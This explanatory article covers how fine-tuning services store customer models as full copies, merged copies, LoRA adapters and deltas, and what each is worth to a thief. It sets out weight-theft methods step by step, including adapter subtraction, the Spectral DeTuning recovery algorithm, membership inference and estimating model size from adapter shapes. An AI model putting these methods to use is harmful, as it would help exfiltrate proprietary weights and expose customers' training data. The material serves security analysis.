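# Customer Fine-Tuned Models as Stored Copies of Model Weights

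## What a fine-tuned model is and why stored copies matter

A fine-tuned model is an AI model that someone has trained further, on a smaller and more specific set of examples, after its developer finished the original training. Several AI companies and cloud providers sell this as a service. For example, an insurer might upload a few hundred claims letters with the replies its staff would have written. The provider trains the model on its own machines and hosts it for the insurer to use. Each job leaves files on the provider's disks. Some are small and cannot run alone, but others are complete working copies of a model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to build. The provider has to decide where to keep these copies, who may read them and when to delete them.

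### Weights, base models and checkpoints

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a much shorter description of how to combine them, called the architecture. Training produces the weights. The model predicts the next piece of a text, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and this repeats across an enormous amount of text. Once training ends, anyone who has all the weights and knows the architecture can run the model without the training data. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each.

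Fine-tuning repeats the same process, starting from the finished weights of a model called the base model. The customer's share of the work is tiny by comparison. *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, Microsoft's manual for its Foundry service, sets a minimum of ten examples and suggests starting with fifty good ones, but recommends hundreds or thousands for a useful result. One pass through all the examples is called an epoch.

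A training job saves its progress as it runs, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. Microsoft's service saves one at the end of every epoch, and when the job finishes, the customer can choose among the three most recent. An earlier checkpoint may work better than the last, because a model that trains too long on too few examples starts to memorise them. Pausing a job on an OpenAI model also produces a checkpoint. With Tinker, a fine-tuning service from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab, the customer decides when to save. The company's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists a function called save_state, which the customer's own code calls to save the state of the training.

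A checkpoint saved so that training can resume usually contains more than the model's weights. The software also needs the running averages it uses to calculate each weight update. Adam, the usual training algorithm, stores two of these averages for every weight being trained, so the checkpoint can be several times the size of the model.

### Complete copies and adapters

A full fine-tune may change every weight, and it yields a complete modified copy of the base model. For GPT-3 that means another 350 gigabytes per customer, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft considered prohibitively expensive when they introduced an alternative in 2021. They called it low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the base weights alone and learns a compact correction to them:

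W' = W + BA

Here W is one of the model's many matrices (grids of numbers), with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, so their product BA has the same shape as W and can be added to it. The engineer chooses r, called the rank, to be far smaller than d or k. Training freezes W and changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so at the first step BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a constant, α/r, that sets how strongly the correction affects the model. The construction has barely changed since; *BaLoRA*, a variant from May 2026, restates the same formula and builds on it.

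The rank of a grid of numbers is the number of independent patterns it contains. A ten-by-ten multiplication table has a hundred entries but a rank of one, because every row is a multiple of the top row, so the table can be rebuilt from its top row and left-hand column. In a correction of rank four, every row is a mixture of the same four rows. "Low rank" means that a few patterns are enough, and LoRA works to the extent that this is true of the change a model needs for a new task.

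Each square attention matrix in GPT-3 has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million numbers. At rank four, A and B together hold 98,304. An adapter is the file that stores these small matrices, and for GPT-3 it can be as small as 35 megabytes. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred adapted models would take up 354 gigabytes, nearly all of it for the single shared base model, while a hundred complete copies would take up 35 terabytes.

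An adapter works only with its base model. However, an engineer can add BA to the base weights W once and store the sum, W', as a merged copy. This copy is a complete set of weights, as large as the base, and runs on its own. Engineers merge because it saves a little computation each time the model answers. Anyone who has the adapter can recover W by subtracting BA from W'. The same training job can therefore produce a 35-megabyte file or a 350-gigabyte one, depending on a choice about serving speed that the customer may never hear about.

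A delta is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of a reference model, usually the base. For a LoRA job, the delta is BA. After a full fine-tune, it contains as many numbers as the model, but most are small, and a provider can store them compressed and add them back when a request arrives. The term "checkpoint" refers to when a file was saved. A checkpoint may contain complete weights or only an adapter, and a customer who deploys one sees no difference.

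### What a thief gains

A developer that keeps its weights private can control how people use the model. Every request passes through its servers, where it can filter content, keep logs, ban accounts or withdraw the model. A thief who has the weights can run the model elsewhere, where the developer has none of these controls.

Someone who steals a copy of a model can remove much of what the developer trained into it. The UK AI Security Institute warns that others can strip the safeguards from open-weight models (those whose developers publish the weights) quickly and cheaply. They usually do this by fine-tuning, which is no harder on a stolen copy than on a published one.

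Thieves also have a financial incentive, because running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running an already trained model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Besides the weights and computing power, a thief needs only the model's architecture, which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The developer cannot take back a leaked copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports on Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

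RAND left out open-weight models, since securing particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. When a customer fine-tunes an open-weight model, only what that training added is left to protect.

### The advice to centralize copies

Concern about the number and location of copies goes back to the same RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system could probably stop. One of the main recommendations for level two, which is well below what stopping a determined state would require, is to centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. A security team can monitor only the copies it knows about, and RAND called centralization critical because so many other measures depend on it.

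The experts largely agreed about levels one and two and disagreed mostly about the higher ones, so this advice is among the least disputed in the report. RAND also says of the levels as a whole that a thief can still take the model if "additional (less secure) copies of the weights exist", however good the system's security is otherwise. Level three adds dedicated devices for storing weights. Level four isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. Level five disconnects the storage from every outside network except where the model is in production use.

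RAND asked for few *systems* and set no limit on the number of files. This matters for fine-tuning because a provider could follow the advice with ten thousand customer models on one well-guarded store. A provider with only three copies would fall short if it kept them on three neglected servers.

Later guidance keeps the principle and mostly makes it stricter. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a checklist for organisations that deploy AI, includes keeping weights on secure servers and off local devices, encrypting them, and restricting access by role. In a follow-up report on protecting research know-how, RAND assumed that weights "can be centralized and secured", unlike ideas, which spread through documents and people.

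The strictest version comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft for level five. The draft requires the weights of the most sensitive models to be kept, and any fine-tuning of them to be done, in "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that each sit in a single building. A physical limit on bandwidth at the boundary is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if other defences fail. An organisation may have several enclaves, so copies can still multiply, but only inside enclaves. A public fine-tuning service probably could not operate there, because the surrounding network has no outside connections and the draft provides only for internal use of the models.

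Hardware might eventually ease the problem. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a "secure weight module", a tamper-resistant device that would store weights and do all computation on them internally. It is much like the specialised hardware RAND had recommended developing two years earlier. The device would support inference (running the model) and "potentially other functions", which may or may not include training.

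### A service that makes new copies

A fine-tuning service does the opposite. It creates a new weight file for each customer, and its convenience features create more files or move them around. Microsoft's customers can copy checkpoints between subscriptions and start another fine-tuning job from a finished model. If they choose the cheaper "Global" training option, Microsoft copies data and weights to whichever region has capacity. Offering these features isn't careless, since customers want them, but each one gives the security team another place to monitor.

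New fine-tuned model files are also getting cheap to make. According to 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Thinking Machines Lab had its new model Inkling 2 Small fine-tune a much smaller one, Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling 2 Small prepared the data, wrote the tests, compared training plans and corrected its own errors. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426.

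How much the two aims conflict depends on whether the provider stores adapters or complete models. If it keeps adapters separate, the base model can stay on a few systems no matter how many customers sign up. One of RAND's working assumptions is that frontier models are so large that copying them is easier to notice. This doesn't apply to adapters, but a thief gets far less from an adapter. The conflict is worst where complete copies of an unpublished model accumulate, and at least one large provider lets customers create such copies. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists both LoRA and full-rank training, which can change all the weights, for Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon keeps the output in storage it owns, so customers can use the model without holding the file.

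The market is shifting toward open-weight models, though not uniformly. OpenAI is ending its self-serve fine-tuning, which closed to newcomers in May 2026 and will take its last new jobs in January 2027, according to the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Its models can still be fine-tuned through Microsoft, which as of May offered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 in private preview, alongside open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's blog by davevoutila (2026), puts the number of users of fine-tuned versions of those two models in the hundreds. Amazon still listed Nova customization in August. The specialist firms work mainly with open-weight models. Fireworks AI's *Own your specialized intelligence* advertises a platform to run and train them, and Together AI's *Together Post-Training*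 offers to turn Qwen, GLM and Kimi into models the customer owns. Tinker opened in October 2025 with 14 models and has since added more than 20, the largest with a trillion weights. Inkling 2 Small, with 594 billion weights, arrived on November 6, 2026 with a promise to publish its weights the following week.

Some customers now want more than an adapter. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Thomson Reuters began with commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and found that the models improved on the tasks it cared about but got worse at others. The company now takes an open-weight model, continues its pretraining on Thomson Reuters data and then trains it in several further stages. Cursor, Cisco and Reddit are among the firms trying variations of this approach. Training this extensive usually changes all the weights, in which case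 the copy saved after each stage is a complete model.

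## What each kind of stored file is worth to a thief

The most valuable file a fine-tuning service stores is a complete copy of an unpublished model, because a thief can run it as it is. An adapter or a compressed delta works only with its base model. Guarding these files less closely is therefore mostly reasonable when the base is secret and well protected, but not when it is public, since a thief can easily obtain it. Even an adapter that nobody can run reveals something about the model and the customer's data.

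### Complete copies

A full fine-tune and a merged copy both contain every weight, so a thief who takes either one can run it, query it without limit and train it further. AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models* gives an idea of the computing power this takes. The smallest machine it lists for a fully fine-tuned Nova Micro is a g5.12xlarge, which has four mid-range graphics processors with 96 gigabytes of memory in total. Nova 2 Lite needs a p5.48xlarge, which has eight Nvidia H100 chips. That is a lot of hardware for a hobbyist, but a company or a criminal group could rent the equivalent from another cloud provider.

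Of the stored files, a merged copy is the closest to the base model. Subtracting the adapter from it gives back the base weights, so a provider that keeps a job's adapter next to its merged copy is in effect keeping the base model there too. A thief without the adapter has a slightly altered base model, although *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) describes a way to recover the original from several merged copies.

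It is harder to judge how close a full fine-tune is to its base, because the training may have changed every weight. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova customization in Amazon SageMaker AI* recommends the method for customers with tens of thousands of training records, but neither of Amazon's two announcements gives before-and-after scores on general abilities. Tens of thousands of records is still very little compared with the original training data, so the model probably keeps most of its knowledge.

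An experiment on a different question offers some indirect support. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical papers, then Amazon reviews, then computer science papers, then news, for 6,000 steps each. After each stage, they attached an adapter trained on the original model and tested the result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The adapter always did worse than on the original model, but always better than no adapter. An adapter is a correction to particular weights, so it could hardly have helped if the extra training had scrambled them. Among the further-trained versions, the adapter worked best on the last, which had trained the longest.

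Fine-tuning makes some abilities worse, as Thomson Reuters found even with simple LoRA. So a thief who wants a general-purpose model would prefer the original base model.

A rival of the customer might prefer the fine-tuned copy. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning*, a sales page for customised versions of the company's MAI models, includes testimonials from customers. The software firm Optimizely reports that tuning raised its model's score from 66.1 to 83.6 on a test of writing code for A/B experiments, beating OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at roughly a fifteenth of the cost per successful result. AT&T reports that its version of MAI Code 2 Flash outperforms the same OpenAI model at analysing 5G networks and costs 50 times less. The customers picked these tasks, and the page gives no scores on anything else. If the reports are roughly accurate, a competitor who stole one of these models would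 save itself a good deal of work.

Safety training may not survive fine-tuning either, so providers test for it. When a customer pauses a job on an OpenAI model, Microsoft runs safety evaluations before it makes the checkpoint available to deploy. Whether the safeguards survive matters to the paying customer but hardly at all to a thief, who can remove them from a complete copy.

### Why an adapter does not run alone

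A toy model with a single two-by-two matrix is enough to show the problem. Suppose the base weights are

W = [[2, 1], [0, 3]]

and the adapter consists of B = (1, 0), written as a column, and A = (0, 1), written as a row. Multiplying them gives

BA = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]

For the input x = (1, 1), the base weights produce (3, 3), because 2 + 1 = 3 and 0 + 3 = 3. The adapter produces (1, 0). The adapted model adds the two and outputs (4, 3).

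A thief who has only A and B can calculate (1, 0). The missing (3, 3) came from W, and BA gives no information about the entries of W. The same adapter could be added to any other two-by-two matrix. With W = [[7, −4], [1, 9]], the adapted model would output (4, 10). In a real model, the thief would be missing W's contribution at each of dozens of layers, and because each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, the final output would be noise.

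Unlike in the toy example, real training calculates A and B by running the base model, so a real adapter depends on W and in principle carries some trace of it. But the adapter is far too small to hold much of W, and nobody can work out the base model's weights from it. In GPT-3, a rank-four adapter has one number for every 1,536 in the matrix it corrects. Even at rank 16, with a correction on every projection matrix, the adapter for Qwen3-1.7B in *Heirloom* (2026) has 17.4 million numbers, compared with 1.7 billion in the base model.

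### When the thief can get the base

An adapter is useless without its base model, but many thieves can get one. If the customer fine-tuned Qwen or Llama, the base is a free download. *LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that an adapter's metadata usually names its base model, so the thief does not have to guess. When the base is free, a 35-megabyte adapter contains everything the customer paid for. The specialist firms that mainly fine-tune open-weight models should guard adapters as closely as complete copies, since a thief gets the same model from either.

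If the base model is closed, a thief has to steal it as well as the adapters, and the developer loses more from the theft of the base. The adapters still matter to customers, because a thief who has the base gets another company's customised model with each adapter, and an adapter is small enough to send in one or two email attachments. A provider that relies on keeping its base model secret therefore makes the security of every customer's model depend on that secrecy.

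### What the file gives away by itself

A thief can learn some things from an adapter without running anything, including the approximate size of the model. In each pair of adapter matrices, B has as many rows as the weight matrix the pair corrects, and A has as many columns, so their shapes reveal the layer's width. The file usually also labels each pair with its layer number. In a standard transformer, each layer holds about 12d² weights, where d is the width. From an adapter covering all of GPT-3, a thief would find a width of 12,288 and 96 layers, and could calculate 12 × 12,288² × 96, or about 174 billion weights, which is close to the true figure of 175 billion.

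An estimate of the model's size from the adapter's matrix shapes would interest a competitor, because developers of closed models seldom publish such numbers. The method works less well on recent designs that split each layer into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. If the adapter modifies only the attention matrices, its shapes reveal nothing about the experts, and the estimate will be far too low.

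The customer has more to lose, because the weights also carry traces of the training data. In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) trained 36 adapters for one small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 18 public datasets covering medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and stories. Rane reduced each adapter to 48 numbers that anyone can calculate from the file alone. These numbers describe how strong the correction is in each part of the model and how it spreads over different patterns. Rane then tested whether a simple classifier could use them to identify where each adapter came from.

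When the classifier had already seen another adapter from the same dataset, it named the right dataset every time, compared with about 6% for guessing. It was still always right after Rane added adapters trained on fresh samples of the same datasets, so it was recognising the kind of data and not just particular examples. When the dataset was new to it, the classifier named the right subject area only 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With so few datasets, that could be luck, since the more cautious of Rane's two confidence intervals runs from 19% to 64%. The classifier also depended on every adapter having the same rank, and when given five adapters of rank 64, it labelled all of them medical.

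Rane got better results by running the model, with 61% from its internal activations and 64% from its written answers to harmless prompts, such as a request to describe a morning routine. But a thief needs the base model for both methods, and anyone with ordinary access to the fine-tuned model can collect the written answers without stealing a file.

The perfect score on known datasets also depended on having labelled adapters for comparison, all made from the same base model with the same training recipe. A thief with a single stolen file would not have these, but one who copied a provider's entire store might, especially if the job names revealed what some of the customers do.

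Other researchers have found more specific traces. In *W2T* (2026), a linear classifier used only an adapter's weights to predict attributes of its training data, such as the facial features in a set of photographs or the traits of a bird species. Categories of emotion in text were harder to predict. *W2T* also reports predictions of how well an adapter would perform. The method in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) estimates the number of images used to fine-tune an image generator, with an average error of 0.36 images across more than 2,000 adapters. These methods don't recover a customer's documents, but what they reveal could embarrass a customer that wanted to keep the subject of a project quiet.

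### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A thief who also has the base model can use membership inference, which tests whether the customer trained on a particular record. Suppose the thief has a copy of a claims letter and wants to know whether an insurer trained on it. A model predicts text from its training data slightly better than text it has never seen, so the thief runs the letter through the fine-tuned model and measures the error. A low error is weak evidence on its own, because some letters are easy to predict anyway. The thief therefore runs the letter through the base model as well and checks whether fine-tuning reduced the error more than usual.

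Ran and colleagues tested fifteen attacks of this general kind, including five they had improved by adding the comparison with the base model. They used nine LoRA fine-tunes, made from three language models and three datasets with settings meant to avoid memorisation. On Llama-2, the attacks reached an AUC of 0.765 for news articles, 0.721 for chatbot conversations and 0.775 for medical exam questions. An AUC of 0.775 means that, given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the attack picks out the training record 77.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

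Ran and colleagues found that comparing a fine-tuned model with its base consistently made membership inference attacks stronger. They note that an earlier study, which reported that LoRA fine-tuning was safe from such attacks, tried only one. Their finding is evidence against treating adapters as safe because they are small. But an attack that is right about three times in four can't prove that any one person's record was in the training data, and the attacker must already have the record. The risk matters more for a hospital than for a company that trained on its own product descriptions.

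Providers can reduce the risk during training. Ran and colleagues tried four defences, and two helped without spoiling the model. These were dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and leaving certain layers out of the fine-tuning. Both work only during training, so they don't protect adapters already in storage.

### Moving an adapter to another base

A thief who cannot get the right base model might try the adapter on a different one, but it usually will not even fit. *Heirloom* covers how to preserve a phone's personalization when its base model has to be replaced. In its example, the new base has fewer layers, three-quarters of them use a different kind of attention with different matrices, and the vocabulary is larger and numbered differently. As a result, much of the old adapter has nowhere to attach.

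Several methods try to convert adapters instead, including two for image generators. *LoRA-X* (2025) relies on adapters built specially for conversion, while *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) converts ordinary ones and reports images of about the same quality as those from adapters trained directly on the new model.

Xia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-LoRA*, did the same for language models, moving adapters between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1.5 to 3 billion weights. Their method finds the main patterns in each matrix of the old base and in the corresponding matrix of the new one. It then finds the linear map that best aligns the old patterns with the new, and keeps the part of the adapter's correction that fits the aligned patterns. This takes 20 minutes on one small graphics processor and needs no training data.

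Xia and colleagues report that the converted adapters improved on the base model by 0.848% on average, nearly as much as the 0.976% from adapters trained directly. But the sixteen results in their table average about 0.67% for converted adapters and 1.32% for trained ones. Direct training helped most on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where it improved Llama's score by 7.69%, compared with 0.18% for the converted adapter. Conversion clearly succeeded once, on a set of science questions, where a converted adapter raised Gemma's score by 5.26% and a trained one raised it by 2.95%. Most of the directly trained adapters barely helped, so these results are a weak test of whether valuable customisation can be transferred.

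A more basic problem for a thief is that the method needs the old base model's weights as an input. Someone who stole only an adapter does not have those weights, and anyone who has both can already run the adapter on the model it was made for.

An adapter may transfer more easily between closely related models. Xu and colleagues found that an adapter for an older version of Llama kept some of its value on updated versions without conversion. Adjusting how strongly the adapter and the update each counted recovered much more. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, it raised accuracy from 35.6% to 77.2%. This method requires both versions of the base model and examples of the task, which a thief may not have. But developers sometimes build a closed model by further training an open-weight one. A thief who stole an adapter for the closed model could try it on the open-weight model, and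 Xu and colleagues' results suggest that it might partly work. Providers of such closed models should not assume that an adapter is worthless to outsiders.

### Compressed deltas

The delta from a full fine-tune can't run on its own, for the same reason an adapter can't. Suppose a customer fully fine-tunes the toy model above and its weights change from [[2, 1], [0, 3]] to [[2.1, 0.9], [0.2, 3.1]]. The delta is [[0.1, −0.1], [0.2, 0.1]]. For the input (1, 1), the fine-tuned model outputs (3, 3.3), while the delta alone gives (0, 0.3). As before, the entries of W can't be worked out from the delta.

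A delta reveals more than an adapter about the shape of the model. It covers every matrix that training changed. These may include the table that turns words into numbers, and the length of that table is the size of the vocabulary. A delta probably also reveals more about the customer's data, because it records the effects of training in many more numbers, although compression discards some detail. The experiments described above used adapters, so this claim about customer data is a guess.

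Anyone who has the reference model can add the delta to it and get the customer's model, either exactly or approximately depending on the compression. The delta's value to a thief therefore depends on which reference model the provider chose. If Thomson Reuters' newer model were stored as a delta from the open-weight model it started from, a thief could rebuild the company's full model from the delta and a free download, even though the delta would look like a harmless fragment. Security staff need to know the reference model before they can classify the file.

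A delta is also dangerous when stored with its fine-tuned model, because a thief who takes both can subtract the delta from the fine-tuned weights to recover the reference weights. The same method works with an adapter and a merged copy.

### Which closed models are exposed

The worst case for a developer is the theft of a complete copy of a model that is secret and still among the best. Fine-tuning services expose fewer such copies than one might think, partly because most of the closed models they offer are old or small.

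Since July 2026, OpenAI has allowed new fine-tuning jobs only for organisations that had recently used a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will shut down with their base models on January 14, 2027. According to davevoutila, Microsoft supports fine-tuned models after the base model retires, and it has extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers. The weights of a 2024 model will therefore stay in use at Microsoft after OpenAI has withdrawn it. I doubt many thieves would want these weights for their abilities, because newer open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4 are free to download.

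GPT-5 is a better target. Microsoft (2026) announced on May 30 that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which trains the model with rewards for good answers, had moved out of preview, though customers still need approval to use it. But GPT-5 is getting old. OpenAI will retire it from its own service on December 11, 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol instead. Microsoft says it fine-tunes with LoRA. A thief who breaks into the store of customer models gets no working copy of GPT-5 if Microsoft keeps the LoRA adapters separate from the base model. If Microsoft merges them to save computation, each merged copy is nearly as good as the original.

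Amazon's Nova models are more exposed because customers can change all the weights. The 2025 announcement covers full fine-tuning of Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, and the later one adds serving for full-rank versions of Nova 2 Lite. These are complete copies of closed models, although Micro and Lite are the smaller models in the family. According to AWS, customers can pay for LoRA versions by the request, while full fine-tunes need reserved capacity. This difference may reflect how Amazon stores and runs the two kinds of file, with many LoRA adapters sharing one running base model and each full fine-tune needing its own machines.

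It is less clear who controls the complete copies. AWS describes an output bucket (a cloud storage folder) that Amazon owns. But its sample code for serving a full-rank model loads the files from a path that begins with "your-bucket-name", which suggests that the customer owns the bucket, though the name may be only a placeholder. If customers do own these buckets, some complete Nova copies are in customers' own storage, and their safety depends on how carefully each customer manages its passwords and permissions.

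Microsoft's newest offer, MAI Licensed Weights, goes furthest. *MAI Licensed Weights, los modelos de Microsoft en tu Azure* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that companies can customise the MAI models and run them in their own part of Microsoft's Azure cloud, without Microsoft publishing the weights. The licence forbids running them anywhere else, according to *Microsoft lässt Kunden die Gewichte seiner KI-Modelle anpassen* (Dobler, 2026), but a licence does not stop a thief. Microsoft markets these current models against GPT-6.1 Sol, so the argument that fine-tuning exposes only older models does not apply to them. For now Microsoft AI offers the programme only through direct engagements with large customers. It does not specify whether the tuning uses LoRA or changes all the weights, which determines whether each new customer adds another complete copy of a current model.

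The table below compares the files on the assumption that the base model is secret. Where it is public, only the last column matters.

| File | What it yields alone | What it yields with the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | A working model with the customer's changes and probably most of the base's abilities | The exact changes that training made, and stronger tests of whether a record was in the training data |
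| Merged copy | A working model very close to the base | The adapter's correction, by subtraction, and the same tests |
| Adapter | No working model, but layer widths and some clues about the training data | The customer's model, and the same tests |
| Compressed delta | No working model, but the shapes of all the changed matrices and probably clues about the training data | The customer's model, exactly or approximately, if the base is the reference |

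## Recovering the base model from several merged copies

A thief who has a merged copy and its adapter can recover the base model by subtracting the adapter. A thief who has several merged copies of the same base model may not need any adapters, because an algorithm published in 2024 can separate what the copies share from what each customer's training added.

### Subtracting a known adapter

The subtraction is W' − BA = W. In the toy model above, the merged copy is [[2, 2], [0, 3]], and subtracting the adapter's [[0, 1], [0, 0]] gives back [[2, 1], [0, 3]]. The thief also needs the constant α/r that scales BA, but adapters normally come with a settings file that lists α and r.

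Rounding rarely prevents recovery of the original weights. If a storage format keeps only hundredths, a base weight of 2.00 plus an adapter change of 0.013 is stored in the merged copy as 2.01. Subtracting 0.013 gives 1.997, which rounds to 2.00, the original weight. Rounding moves a number by at most half the gap between adjacent storable values, so rounding again after the subtraction restores almost every weight, provided that the base and the merged copy use the same format.

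### How Spectral DeTuning works

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, introduced the algorithm in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* and called it Spectral DeTuning. Its input is a set of merged copies of one base, all made with LoRA. It needs no adapters or training data, and it never runs the model. It handles each matrix in the model separately and looks for the values that make this sum as small as possible:

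Σᵢ ‖W'ᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r

Here W'ᵢ is the matrix in copy i, W is the guess at the base, and Mᵢ is the guess at that copy's correction, which the thief does not have. The double bars mean squaring every entry and adding the results. A sum of zero means that one base plus one low-rank correction per copy exactly reproduces the matrix in every stolen copy.

Solving for everything at once is hard, but it becomes easy if either the base or the corrections are held fixed. The algorithm therefore alternates:

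1. Start with the average of all the copies as the guess at W.
2. Subtract this guess from each copy. Break what remains into separate patterns, ordered by strength (a singular value decomposition), and keep only the strongest r as that copy's Mᵢ.
3. Subtract each Mᵢ from its own copy and average the results to get a better W. Return to step 2.

The starting average is the base plus the average of all the corrections. With five copies, subtracting this average from the first copy leaves 80% of that copy's correction minus 20% of each of the other four. The strongest patterns in the difference therefore come mostly from that copy's own correction, and removing such patterns from each copy brings the next average closer to the base. The whole program is eight lines of Python.

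Horwitz and colleagues found that high ranks made the search slow and inaccurate, so they added a rank scheduler. It first limits each Mᵢ to one pattern, then doubles the limit whenever the sum stops falling, until the limit reaches r. In their test on an image generator, more than 95% of the layers reached a very small error with the scheduler, compared with fewer than 40% without it.

A thief may not know each adapter's rank, or even which copies share a base model. Subtracting copies from one another reveals both. If two copies share a base, the base cancels, and the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the two adapters' ranks. Comparing every pair of copies is enough to work out each adapter's rank, and Horwitz and colleagues did this correctly for hundreds of combinations. If the bases differ, the difference has full rank. When Horwitz and colleagues included a model built on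 Stable Diffusion 1.4 among several built on version 1.5, this check identified it. Someone who copied an unlabelled store could sort it by base model in the same way.

Weights that fine-tuning did not change are the same in every merged copy as in the base model, so they do not need to be recovered. In a standard transformer, about two-thirds of each layer's weights are outside the attention matrices. If a provider's adapters change only the attention matrices, every merged copy contains those two-thirds unchanged.

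### Counting the unknowns

Counting the known and unknown numbers for a single matrix suggests why a few copies might be enough. If the matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, the base has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 unknown weights. Each merged copy gives the thief that many known numbers, but it also adds an unknown adapter, here of rank 16.

The adapter's two matrices, B and A, hold 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers. Different pairs of matrices can give the same product BA. For example, doubling B and halving A leaves it unchanged. This redundancy removes 16 × 16 = 256 unknowns, leaving 130,816, which is less than 1% of the number of values the copy supplies.

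| Merged copies | Known numbers | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,777,216 | 16,908,032 |
| 2 | 33,554,432 | 17,038,848 |
| 3 | 50,331,648 | 17,169,664 |

The two copies in the second row supply nearly twice as many numbers as there are unknowns, but they still don't determine the base. Suppose the copies are W + M₁ and W + M₂. A thief could just as well conclude that the base is W + M₁ + M₂. Subtracting M₂ from that gives the first copy, and subtracting M₁ gives the second, so each copy still differs from this false base by one rank-16 correction. The thief cannot tell from the two files which base is the true one.

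A third copy, W + M₃, usually rules out the false base, W + M₁ + M₂. The two differ by M₃ − M₁ − M₂, which can have a rank of up to 48, and the thief knows that a single adapter has a rank of only 16.

Block, Srinivasan and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified linear model in *Meta-Learning Adaptable Foundation Models* (2024). They were studying how to train models that adapt well, but the mathematical problem is the same. In their model, three or more copies determine the shared matrix uniquely, but two copies can allow infinitely many answers. They also proved that the plain average stays wrong however many copies are included.

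Their proof assumes symmetric adapters whose patterns are independent of one another. Real adapters are not symmetric. Independence is plausible for unrelated customers but not for three checkpoints of one job, whose corrections largely overlap. If every copy contains the same change, no method of this kind can distinguish that change from the base. Even when the answer is unique, it can be hard to find. Block and colleagues constructed cases where a search ends at a wrong answer, although this almost never happened in their random trials.

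### Tests on three models

Horwitz and colleagues tested the algorithm on the image classifier ViT, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the language model Mistral-7B. They fine-tuned each copy of ViT on a different dataset. For Stable Diffusion, they used adapters that people had posted on the sharing site Civitai. They tested Mistral after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and again after preference training, which teaches the model to favour answers that raters preferred.

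The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over the layers. A value one point lower means a squared error ten times smaller.

| Model | Copies used | One copy | Average of copies | Spectral DeTuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | −4.6 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −6.9 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, supervised | 12 | −8.7 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preference | 8 | −9.9 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

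For the supervised version of Mistral, the typical error in a weight fell from about 0.00002 with averaging to about 0.000000006 with the algorithm. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of perceived difference between images, pictures from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original's by 0.009, while those from the averaged model differed by 0.482. A thief could also tell whether the attack had worked, because the sum that the algorithm minimises tracked the true error almost perfectly.

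Recovering Mistral-7B took less than five minutes on a cluster of RTX 2080s, gaming cards from 2018. If recovery time is proportional to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about 12 hours on the same cluster. Stealing the copies would probably be harder, since eight copies of a model the size of GPT-3 take up 2.8 terabytes.

The attack failed in one setting, rank-32 adapters on ViT, where the error was −4.8 in one set of runs, no better than averaging, and −9.6 in another. The copies contained enough information, since a ViT matrix has 768 rows and columns, so each copy supplies 589,824 numbers and adds only 48,128 unknowns. The search must therefore have stalled. But the attack succeeded on Stable Diffusion at the same rank, and even with six adapters of mixed ranks up to 100, so a provider can't rely on high ranks for protection.

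These results are from 2024, and the largest model has 7 billion weights. The count should favour the thief more with wider matrices, because the number of weights grows with the square of the width, while the number of unknowns in an adapter grows only in proportion to the width. The bigger uncertainty for today's services is how they store the weights.

### Rounding and quantization

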